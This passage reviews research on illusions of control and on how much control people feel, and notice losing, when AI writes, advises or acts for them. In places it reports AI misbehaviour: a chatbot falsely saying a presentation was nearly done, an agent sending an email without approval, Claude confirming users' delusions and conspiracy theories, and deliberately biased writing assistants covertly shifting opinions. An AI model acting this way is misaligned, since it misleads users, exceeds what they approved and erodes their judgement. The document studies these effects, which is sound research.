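However, Yarritu's participants judged whether a drug worked, not how much control they felt. A spectator can believe that a drug cures people without feeling that she has cured anyone. The experiments therefore show how people come to believe that an action is effective, but a control rating may reflect more than that belief. The active participants also had little at stake, since the patients were imaginary.

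### Why success looks like influence

One explanation is that people give the four cells of the table unequal weight. Suppose the dispatcher counts a and d as evidence that her adjustments help, and b and c as evidence that they don't. She then has 68 cases for and 32 against with the good software, and the reverse with the bad software. She would conclude that her adjustments help with the good software and do harm with the bad, although ΔP is 0 for both.

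This simple rule fails because she adjusts most of the routes. If she adjusted half of them, the four cells would contain 40, 10, 40 and 10 with the good software, and the evidence would be even, at 50 to 50. But most people give extra weight to cell a, where action and success coincide. If she counts those cases twice, the balance becomes 90 to 50 with the good software and 60 to 50 with the bad. Extra weight on cell a produces an outcome-density effect even in someone who acts only half the time.

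A second explanation concerns the order in which people learn. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain animal conditioning, assigns a strength to everything that might predict an outcome. After each event, the strength of everything present changes:

change in strength = learning rate × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the prediction is the sum of the strengths of the possible causes present. For the dispatcher, these causes are her adjustment, present on some routes, and the background of software, drivers and roads, present on all of them. In a computer simulation, Matute and colleagues used settings that amount to learning rates of 0.24 for the action and 0.08 for the background.

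If she adjusts the first route and the driver is on time, the error is 1, because the prediction was 0. The strengths rise to 0.24 for the adjustment and 0.08 for the background. If the same thing happens again, the prediction is 0.32 and the error is 0.68. The strengths rise to about 0.40 and 0.13, so the adjustment has three quarters of the total strength even though it has no effect.

Routes that she leaves alone correct the mistake. When one of those drivers arrives on time, the error is large because the background predicts only 0.13, and only the background gains. As it grows stronger, the predictions for adjusted routes become too high, and the adjustment loses strength. Eventually the background reaches 0.8 and the adjustment falls to 0. But this takes a long time if she leaves few routes alone. With the same learning rates, the average strength of the adjustment would be:

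| Routes she adjusts | Drivers on time | After 10 routes | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

ΔP is 0 in every row. The rule thus produces both density effects, and it fits the finding that people still have the illusion after 50 or 100 trials. It also implies that the illusion should fade with enough experience.

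The learning rule cannot be the whole explanation, though. Jenkins and Ward also gave students finished summaries of how often each outcome had followed each response, so there was nothing to learn trial by trial. Those who judged by scores gave a median rating of 77 to a summary with 48 successes and a ΔP of 0, and 35 to one with 35 successes and a ΔP of 0.5. They still judged by successes, which fits unequal weighting better than the learning rule.

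The psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed that people try to estimate something other than ΔP, called causal power. An action can help only in cases that would otherwise have failed, so for an action that promotes the outcome:

causal power = ΔP / (1 − probability of success without the action)

If 90 per cent of the routes a dispatcher adjusts and 80 per cent of the others are on time, ΔP is only 0.1. Causal power is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, because the dispatcher prevented delays on half of the routes that would otherwise have been late. So people who rate a real influence above its ΔP may be reasoning well. Causal power doesn't explain the illusion of control, since it is 0 whenever ΔP is 0.

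People also see only a sample of cases. With 80 adjusted routes, 20 others and a success rate of 80 per cent, chance would typically shift the observed ΔP by about 0.1 in either direction. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, simulated observers who were sensitive to such accidental correlations developed illusions of control without any further bias. Calculating causal power would magnify these chance differences when success is common. For example, success rates of 96 per cent with action and 95 per cent without it give a causal power of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, even if the difference is due to chance. But chance makes inaction look better as often as it makes action look better, so it explains some individual illusions better than it explains why average ratings rise with the success rate.

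### Are depressed people more realistic?

Alloy and Abramson's 1979 experiments also showed that mildly depressed students judged their control over the light fairly accurately, while nondepressed students overestimated it when the light came on often or when they wanted it to come on. This result became famous, and the idea that depressed people judge their control more accurately became known as depressive realism.

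Blanco and colleagues suspected that depressed people are just less active. Among their 49 students, those with more depressive symptoms pressed the space bar less often and gave lower ratings, though the link with ratings fell just short of statistical significance. Among the internet volunteers, whose instructions told them how often to press, symptoms predicted neither pressing nor ratings. On this account, depressed people give lower ratings because they see more of what happens when they do nothing, not because they reason better.

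Msetfi and colleagues found depressive realism only when the light came on often and the gaps between trials were long. During a gap, participants can't press the button and the light never comes on. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* points out that if people count the gaps as cases of no action and no outcome, the contingency is positive. On this account, people who conclude that they have some control are right about what they saw, and the depressed participants overlooked part of the evidence.

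Depressive realism, the tendency of depressed people to judge more accurately than non-depressed people, is at best a very small effect. In *Depressive realism*, Moore and Fresco (2012) combined 75 studies with 7,305 people and found an overall effect of 0.07 standard deviations. Both depressed and non-depressed people were too optimistic on average.

*Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered replication with 246 online workers and 134 students. Over 40 rounds, participants chose whether to press a button and saw whether a light came on. For some, the light came on a quarter or three quarters of the time whether or not they pressed the button, while others had some real control. The researchers found no evidence that depressive symptoms were related to illusory control. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People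 Are Just More Realistic*, online workers who were more depressed overestimated their control, possibly because of anxiety.

Some evidence still favours the original claim. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* tested people in daily life with an app whose sounds they could not influence. Mildly depressed users rated their control close to zero, while others overestimated theirs. But a low rating is correct in such a test even if it comes from general pessimism. To show that depressed people judge their control more accurately, researchers would also have to find that they give high ratings when they have a lot of control.

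### Learning to hold back

Offering people money for accuracy is one way to test whether they judge carelessly because they don't care about the answer. Vinas and colleagues offered some participants up to £2, on top of a £1 fee, for rating the useless drug accurately. The offer made no detectable difference. The evidence favoured no effect by about 6 to 1 when the offer came just before the rating, and by about 5 to 1 when it came before the first patient. Participants may have thought their answers were already accurate.

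Instructions worked better. In the third experiment, half of the 200 participants read instructions to find out whether the drug was effective by comparing recovery with and without it. They treated fewer patients and rated the drug lower than the other half did, although the instructions explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Vinas and colleagues conclude that the instructions helped only people with an ample budget, but their test did not show that the effect differed between the two budgets, so the instructions may have helped both groups.

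Instruction seems to need to be fairly specific to reduce the illusion. *Instruction on the Scientific Method* found that teaching people how to test a cause reduced the illusion but did not remove it. But in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, published in 2025, telling people that chance had decided which patients got the treatment did not help. Random assignment makes it fair to compare treated and untreated patients, but people still have to make that comparison.

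The most direct remedy is to act less often. In an earlier experiment by Matute, people who tried to produce an outcome acted most of the time and believed they controlled it. Others, whom she told to test their control by acting about half the time, realized they had none. Matute and colleagues recommend that health campaigns feature people who recovered without a useless treatment, since people can also learn from untreated cases by watching. Outside the laboratory, holding back can be risky. A patient in pain won't willingly skip a pill she believes in, and the dispatcher won't want to leave a route alone when it looks wrong.

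### A system that usually succeeds

None of these experiments used an automated system or advice from an AI, so applying their results to such systems is an inference. They suggest that a causal illusion should be strongest when a system nearly always succeeds and its user keeps stepping in. A reliable system raises the outcome density by itself. Many systems also make it easy to step in, as when someone rewords a request to an AI assistant or edits a line of its draft, and people act more often when acting takes little effort.

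Suppose the dispatcher's software improves until 95 per cent of drivers are on time, and she still adjusts 80 of every 100 routes, with no effect. She will see 76 of the adjusted routes succeed and 4 fail, while 19 of the 20 routes she leaves alone succeed and 1 fails. Her adjustments will coincide with success more often than they did before the software improved, and she will have only one example of a driver running late when she didn't intervene.

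She would also find it hard to detect a real benefit. If her adjustments cut the share of late drivers from 5 to 2 per cent, she would need about 600 adjusted routes and 600 unadjusted ones for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Few people keep such records, so she could be confident in her adjustments whether or not they help.

Reliability could also weaken the illusion. A dispatcher who trusts the software may stop adjusting routes, which leaves few coincidences to mislead her. The software is also another obvious explanation for success. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, someone who had first watched it succeed alone 80 per cent of the time would start with a background strength of about 0.8. Her first successful adjustment would then gain only 0.24 × 0.2, or about 0.05, instead of 0.24, and later failures would cancel such gains on average.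 The illusion should therefore be strongest in people who start adjusting routes on their first day, before they have seen how the software performs without them.

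## How much control do people feel when AI writes, advises or acts for them?

People usually feel more control over a text when an AI system asks them questions than when it drafts sentences for them. Yet many regular users feel that AI makes them more capable, even when it does much of the work. Most of the evidence consists of ratings and interviews from people using language models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants. Few experiments have measured how much control people feel while an AI agent carries out a long task.

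### Drafting sentences or asking questions

In *LLM Asks, You Write* (Chen, Rau and Ma, 2025), 16 students wrote two short texts about their own lives, with up to ten minutes for each. For one text, the students prompted a chatbot, which could write as much as they liked. For the other, the chatbot asked questions and suggested ideas while they wrote, and polished the draft if they asked.

| | Chatbot drafted on request | Chatbot asked questions |
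|---|---|---|
| Average agency rating | 5.24 | 5.79 |
| Average ownership rating | 3.47 | 4.19 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 37% | 23% |
| Share of time spent writing | 39% | 57% |

The higher ratings were probably justified, since the students did more of the writing when the chatbot asked questions. Two days later, they also rated those texts as more authentic and thought they could better reproduce them. But the time students spent writing only roughly measures their influence on the text, because the chatbot could reword the whole draft at the end.

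Fiction writers showed a similar pattern in a study at CHI 2026, a leading human–computer interaction conference. In *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 15 people outline two stories, spending 45 minutes on each. Another participant played the AI and sent suggestions, mostly with a language model's help. In one session, the suggestions were ready-made next sentences that the writer could add with a click. In the other, they were questions about where the plot might go, and clicking "Like" did not change the draft.

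Writers reported more autonomy and ownership with the questions, and thought the AI had contributed less. They also found the work more mentally demanding and felt more rushed. Chen's students reported no extra workload, perhaps because answering questions about your own life is easier than inventing a plot.

Across Yin's sessions, writers who thought the AI had contributed more tended to feel less autonomous, but some rated both their autonomy and the AI's contribution highly. Yin and colleagues think the AI inspired these writers without taking over. To test this, they estimated how much new vocabulary a writer added after seeing the suggestions, then divided it by how similar the new text was to the suggestions. Sessions with a high ratio tended to have high combined ratings of autonomy and AI contribution. However, a writer who ignored a suggestion and wrote something quite different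 would also get a high ratio, so the ratio is a doubtful measure of inspiration.

In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), eight people did creative work with an AI system that asks before it generates anything. They were generally positive about their agency and their control over the process, but disagreed about ownership and authorship of the result.

### What makes a text feel like one's own?

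How writers feel depends on more than the number of words an AI contributes. *Plotania* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also presented at CHI, tested two additions to a writing tool with 20 hobbyist and emerging writers. One was a set of simulated readers, such as a "ruthless reviewer", who commented on the story as it developed. The other showed how much of the text came from the AI and how much from the writer.

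The simulated readers made writers more aware of their audience but lowered their sense of creative agency. Hu and colleagues suggest that writers began to perform for the readers. The display of where their text came from made some writers anxious, and they used the AI less to keep their own share of the text high. They may therefore have had more influence over the text without enjoying it more. An earlier system by Hoque and colleagues also showed writers where their text came from, but it increased their sense of agency and ownership.

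The way an interface presents the AI can also affect how people think about control. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) gave each of 18 writers one of three systems with identical functions. One looked like a conversation with a partner, another like a set of tools, and the third like magic, with wands and sparkles. The conversational version drew writers' attention to the ideas the AI had contributed, while the tool-like version changed where they expected to have control. With about six writers per version, the interviews are better evidence of how writers think about control than of how much each design changes it.

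Carrera and colleagues also found that writers could feel a text was theirs because of its style, its ideas or the effort they had put in. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), users of a writing assistant said that a text was theirs if it contained their ideas or if they had done the writing. Someone who gives an AI her argument and accepts its prose could therefore reasonably say either that the text is hers or that it isn't.

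Rating scales can combine different judgements into one number. The autonomy scale in *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) averages agreement with three statements: that the participant was writing while the AI assisted, that the outcome matched her intention and plan, and that she had full control over the content. The second could be true even if the AI wrote the whole text. Yin and colleagues instead used a single statement about full control over the creative process and a high level of autonomy. Improvements on the two scales are therefore hard to compare.

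*Authorship Drift* (2026) notes that people's claims of authorship can differ from their objective contributions, but that few studies have systematically examined both. Writers' ratings also cannot capture AI influence they fail to notice.

### Feeling more capable

Experiments on writing compare ways of using AI, but people may also compare life with AI to life without it. In the Google-funded study *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Between April and June 2025, participants recorded examples of their AI use, and the researchers interviewed them in their homes and offices.

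Participants most often said that using AI had increased their ability to shape their lives. Beacock and colleagues call this perceived agency, and distinguish it from the sense of agency, which concerns particular actions. Participants said AI helped them get tasks done, think clearly, manage emotions, handle relationships and deal with institutions. One man used a photograph and a chatbot to identify a part he needed to fix a door. A parent in Singapore learned enough about autism to judge the expertise of a child's clinicians.

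These gains often mattered more to participants than the AI's mistakes. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using AI because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult.

People with unpredictable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains in how capable they felt, while some who were already secure and confident reported none. Others worried about losing skills. An American who used AI for data analysis had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum, and feared he was "getting dumb".

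Beacock and colleagues warn that some of these gains may be illusory, and that others may be gains in confidence without new skills or practical benefits. AI could also help people now while weakening their ability to act later. Participants generally did not feel more able to influence the job market, government or AI itself, even when they felt more capable personally.

We can't tell from the interviews how large the real gains were. One woman in Singapore credited AI with her faster career growth and higher pay, but we don't know how her career would have gone without it. Beacock and colleagues also chose people who used AI heavily, and people who had tried AI and given it up might have described different experiences. Most of those interviewed used chatbots, since agents were not yet widespread.

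### Control over the outcome and control over the process

In *AI and Agency*, Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two things people may mean when they say AI gives them control. Outcome control is the ability to achieve what one wants. The researchers examined it by asking where people felt AI had made them more capable. Process control is control over the experience of using the AI, including what it produces.

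Two studies drew on a nationally representative sample of Americans who used generative AI. In the first, people valued AI mainly for practical purposes such as completing tasks, finding information and learning, and they reported the most benefit from these uses. Social and emotional benefits were less common. Beacock's participants described such benefits vividly, perhaps because they used AI every day and the interviewers asked about their personal lives.

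In the second study, people who felt more able to shape the AI's outputs also felt more control over their experience with it and reported larger gains in capability. This does not establish that being able to shape the outputs makes people more capable, because people who are skilled with AI or enthusiastic about it may rate both their control and their gains highly.

The distinction between control over the outcome and control over the process explains how someone can feel both more capable and less in charge. Suppose a researcher who struggles with English asks an AI to write a grant application. She can now submit a good application on time, so she has more control over the outcome. But the AI chose the structure and most of the words, so she has less control over the process than if she had written it herself.

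This is compatible with Iyer's finding that the two kinds of control go together. Suppose Ann and Ben rate their capability and process control from 1 to 7 with two writing tools:

| | Tool that asks questions | Tool that drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: capability, process control | 6, 6 | 7, 4 |
| Ben: capability, process control | 3, 4 | 4, 2 |

With either tool, Ann rates both kinds of control higher than Ben does, so a survey would find that the two ratings are positively correlated. But when either of them switches to the drafting tool, their capability rating rises and their process control rating falls. Comparisons between users therefore cannot show what will happen when one user delegates more.

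### Choosing when to rely on AI

When AI gives advice, the person can still reject it, so she keeps some control over the process even if the AI did all the analysis. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) distinguishes consultation from delegation on this basis. Someone who asks for travel ideas and then decides for herself is consulting the AI, but if she accepts its itinerary without changes, she has delegated the decision.

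In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 people checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images, with a simulated AI that had a fixed accuracy for each task. They could accept its answer or act independently. Their choice depended most on how accurate they thought the AI was. Biswas and colleagues are inconsistent about self-confidence. In their abstract, they write that it independently reduced reliance, but in their introduction they write that it did not predict delegation once they had accounted for beliefs about the AI.

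People learned from the AI's successes and failures, but changed their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a user initially thinks that an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen it get 8 of 10 answers right. She then sees it get only 4 of the next 10 right. According to Bayes' rule, her new estimate should be:

(8 + 4) / (10 + 10) = 60 per cent

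If she changes her mind only half as much, she will end up at 70 per cent. If she thinks she would be right 65 per cent of the time on her own, she will keep accepting the AI's answers when she should stop. She can take back the decision whenever she likes, but she will see no reason to because her belief is out of date.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. If people's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues say that rational users would start afresh, but that is debatable, because if someone knows that the same system is helping with both tasks, its performance on the first may be some evidence about the second.

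In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) studied efficacy beliefs, which are people's beliefs about how well they or an AI can do a task. For each case, the 240 participants either judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 or handed the decision to an AI. They rated their own ability and the AI's before they started, and again for individual cases. Some also saw information about the data, the AI's performance, or both.

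Participants' initial beliefs still influenced how they judged individual cases, especially how they judged their own ability. They also rated the AI higher on individual cases than they had beforehand, which Spitzer and Holstein call "AI optimism", although raising one's opinion after seeing the cases is not necessarily a mistake. Information about the AI's performance removed the difference between the earlier and later ratings, but it also made people's decisions to delegate depend more on how their judgements of a case differed from their initial beliefs.

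These departures affected who did the work more than how well the person and the AI performed together. Someone may keep a case because she feels especially able to judge it, and still do no better than if she had handed it over. Neither experiment measured how much control people felt, so a decision to delegate isn't evidence that they felt little control. They may have delegated because they thought the AI was more accurate.

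### When the computer carries out the task

In the simplest form of delegated action, a person gives one instruction and a computer carries it out. Didion and colleagues tested this online with 50 people who tried to win points by moving a ghost left or right. In one condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key, and in the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. In both conditions, the computer announced the direction and then moved the ghost.

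Participants mostly gave high ratings for having caused the ghost's movement when they had chosen its direction, and low ratings when they had pressed the space bar and the computer had chosen. Ratings after the space bar were low even when the ghost won points, so success alone did not make people feel responsible. In both cases the ghost moved only because they had pressed a key, so they were apparently judging their influence over where it went rather than whether it moved. Most requests to an AI agent fall somewhere between these two cases, because the user makes some decisions and leaves others to the agent.

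Studies of agents that work through many steps have mostly measured things other than how much control people feel. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send emails. The students rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each of five tasks.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
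|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where users accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent acted without their approval. It also appeared in the planning task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without telling them. Students had unusually low trust in the agent in the email task and an unusually strong demand for approval, which the researchers attribute to sending an email being irreversible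 and visible to other people. But the email also got the lowest rating for success, so doubts about its quality may have contributed.

It is also debatable whether the agent exceeded its authority. Its task was to draft and send an email. One student acknowledged telling it to send the email but still thought the agent should have paused. The student had chosen to have an email sent but, perhaps without realizing it, had given up control over the final wording. Asking to see the draft first would probably have prevented this.

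People may not feel more in control when a tool helps them oversee AI agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested such a tool for developers who run several coding agents at once. The tool helped them notice when an agent needed attention, but did not significantly improve their success at intervening or their sense of control. Some said that tracking the agents on their own had strengthened their sense of control, and the tool took over that work.

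*Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students who had used AI agents to write both the specification and the code for a software project. Of these, 27 per cent agreed that the code was truly theirs and 48 per cent disagreed. One student felt like the builder of the project but admitted, "I know I do not really master the code." Another found that the agent had left out required features even though the tests kept passing. Some tried to stay in control by approving every change, making the agent ask before it decided, or writing part of the code by hand. The survey did not test whether these methods worked.

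### Measuring control during mental work

In most of these studies, participants gave ratings only after a task or session, so the ratings could miss changes along the way. Many of the tasks were also short, so the studies provide little evidence about how people feel after months of working with AI.

Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Whose mind is it anyway?*, looked for better measures of the sense of agency in research on technology that supports thinking, memory and decisions. They screened 434 papers from 2003 to 2023 and found 27 relevant ones, but hardly any way to track it during mental work. Researchers had used brain recordings to track the sense of agency during movement, but rarely during purely mental tasks.

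Villa and colleagues then analysed brain recordings from 27 people who played a card game about risk, with and without what they believed was help from an AI. Electrical activity in the alpha and low beta frequency ranges differed between the two conditions. The team proposes using such recordings to measure perceived agency continuously. But people who think an AI is helping them may also pay less attention, make less effort or feel more confident. To show that the recordings measure felt control, researchers would have to change how much control people feel while keeping attention, effort and confidence the same.

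## Do people notice when an AI system has shaped their choice?

People may not notice when an AI system has steered their decision, although they assume they would have noticed when they say they controlled it. In experiments with biased AI writing assistants, most users thought the assistant was balanced while their opinions moved towards its side. This shift does not necessarily mean that they lost control, because people can also change their minds for good reasons.

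### The wrong photograph

The best-known evidence that people miss such interference comes from an experiment that didn't involve AI. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice, but on three of these trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

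Participants pointed out only 13 per cent of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting those they reported in an interview afterwards. They missed swaps between very different faces about as often as swaps between similar ones. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

Most participants then explained a choice they hadn't made. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face in the photo they were holding. Someone who had chosen a blonde woman, for example, might praise the other woman's dark hair. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices.

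Later experiments found the same effect with opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed two of each participant's answers to a survey on moral questions. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one reversal, and participants often argued for the opposite of what they had just said. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered answers to a political survey, and participants detected at most 22 per cent of the changes.

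Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* that people in Argentina were less confident about answers the researchers had altered, even when they didn't point out the change. They may have sensed that something was wrong.

### Noticing without saying so

People may keep quiet about a swap because complaining would mean accusing the experimenter of a mistake or a trick, or admitting that they might have made a mistake themselves. In a replication in Singapore (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*), 12 of the 32 participants pointed out at least one swap, but 7 of those 12 then did not point out a later one.

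*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether people notice more than they report. Its 64 participants chose between pictures on a screen, and on 8 of 30 trials the computer showed them the picture they had rejected. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked participants to find the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30 pairs. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, a study of 119 people, also counted swaps that participants reported only later.

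| Study | Reported at the time | Reported at the time or later |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces | 13% of swaps | At most 26% of swaps |
| Taya and colleagues, faces | 17% of swaps | 75% of participants |
| *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* | 19% of swaps | 61% of swaps |
| Grassi and colleagues, colour photographs | 56% of swaps | 92% of swaps |
| Grassi and colleagues, faces | 60% of swaps | 72% of swaps |

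The later reports may include some guesses, since people who have just heard about a trick may claim to have seen it. With colour photographs, though, participants correctly picked out 83 per cent of the swaps they had not reported and wrongly picked only about 3 per cent of the other pairs, which guessing can't explain. Some had thought they pressed the wrong key, and others had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Of the ten who never objected, eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen anyway. A fluent explanation of the wrong choice therefore doesn't prove that the speaker was fooled.

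With faces, participants picked out only 29 per cent of unreported swaps. That probably understates how many they noticed, because they also failed to pick out nearly half of the swaps they had reported aloud. Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of all unreported swaps, but this figure comes mostly from the photographs. Participants' pupils also widened at unreported swaps, as pupils do at surprises, but this doesn't show that participants knew what had surprised them.

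Choice blindness is therefore probably weaker than the original 13 per cent detection rate suggests, though people do miss some swaps. Participants had also made a definite choice a few seconds earlier and could compare the result with it, which users of AI often can't do. Someone who forms her opinion while an assistant suggests sentences may have no earlier opinion to compare.

### An assistant that takes sides

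In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made its suggestions favorable to social media in one group and critical of it in the other.

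People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue for the side it favoured. They wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves, so they didn't simply accept whatever it offered. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the assistant that favoured social media said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. Attitudes shifted by an average of 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, both small effects.

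Few users noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Of those who already agreed with it, 10 per cent said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. When Jakesch and colleagues asked users whether the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, about 34 per cent of those who already agreed with it and 20 per cent of those who disagreed said yes.

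Most of the people who denied that the assistant had influenced them could have been right. The favourable assistant raised the share of people who approved of social media by 10 percentage points, so it may have changed the answers of as few as one person in ten. To find out who was wrong, researchers would need to know what each person would have thought without the assistant.

An AI writing assistant may distort people's memories of their earlier opinions, so those memories may not help them much in working out whether they have changed their minds. At the end of the study, participants said what they had thought about social media before they started writing. Even these answers differed by about 14 per cent of a standard deviation depending on which assistant they had used.

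### Do warnings help?

Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Those who received AI suggestions favouring testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions.

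Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and this had a weaker effect than using the assistant. So the arguments alone don't seem to explain the whole shift. But people may have paid more attention to an argument that appeared in the middle of their own sentence than to one on a list.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, so the results did not rely on memory. People who wrote with a biased assistant shifted towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

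The researchers told some participants about the bias before the writing task and others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in their opinions. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The experiments measured opinions only shortly after the task, so the effect might fade. The researchers also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than current models, and deliberately made them one-sided.

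Warnings worked somewhat better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, in which people classified patterns of dark and light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong advice about one kind of pattern. In the second phase, people who had read a warning about AI errors got 15 per cent of those patterns wrong, compared with 24 per cent for people without the warning and 6 per cent for people who had worked without AI. A warning may help more in this task than with opinions on the death penalty because people can check the advice by looking at the pattern.

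### Looking for lost influence in real conversations

Experiments can measure how a deliberately biased assistant affects people, but they can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic.

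They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has this potential if Claude confirms a user's delusion, or if the user lets Claude decide whether her partner is a bad person or what to write to him.

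One Claude model removed conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. Severe cases were rare, and Anthropic reports them in 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest share for any topic, and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

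The rates for severe cases are less certain than they look. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level error could confuse moderate with severe. Moderate cases of distorted beliefs were about five times as common as severe ones, so if a fifth of them were really severe, the severe rate would double.

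Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had acted on what Claude told them. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then told Claude they regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and most of these users still believed them. The researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and signs of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. These are probably underestimates, because users may not notice a problem or may regret a message without telling Claude.

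The researchers also analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average where users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs.

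The same users did not rate their conversations twice, so the ratings don't show that people like the influence at first and reject it later. The researchers also identified many of the harmful cases by looking for expressions of regret, so low ratings for those cases are to be expected. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative, since they suggest that satisfied users may be the ones who noticed the influence least.

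### Influence a person would accept

None of this shows that a change of opinion is a loss of control. People are also influenced by one another without noticing. A student may pick up a friend's view of fracking over several dinners and later think she worked it out herself, but few people would say she lost control of her opinions.

A change of mind can also be reasonable. Suppose a woman who has never thought much about standardized tests is writing about them, and the assistant suggests that tests help universities find talented students from little-known schools. If she finds this convincing and changes her mind, she has learned something. She also kept full influence over her essay, since she could have ignored every suggestion. Patients similarly defer to doctors, often for good reasons, and Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone or changing one's behaviour is not disempowering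 in itself.

The influence more clearly threatens her control if she would reject it once she understood how it had worked. She might learn that the company had set the assistant to favour testing and still think the argument was good. But if she learned that she had changed her mind only because agreeing took a single keypress, she would probably want to reconsider.

The writing experiments can't separate these cases, because the suggestions both made one side easier to express and gave arguments for it. Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistant affected people's writing from the first sentence, whereas we might expect arguments to persuade people gradually. A better test would keep the suggestions equally easy to accept and vary the quality of their arguments. If weak arguments moved people as much as strong ones, the arguments would not explain the shift. Researchers could also show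 people the best arguments for the other side afterwards and see whether they kept their new opinions.

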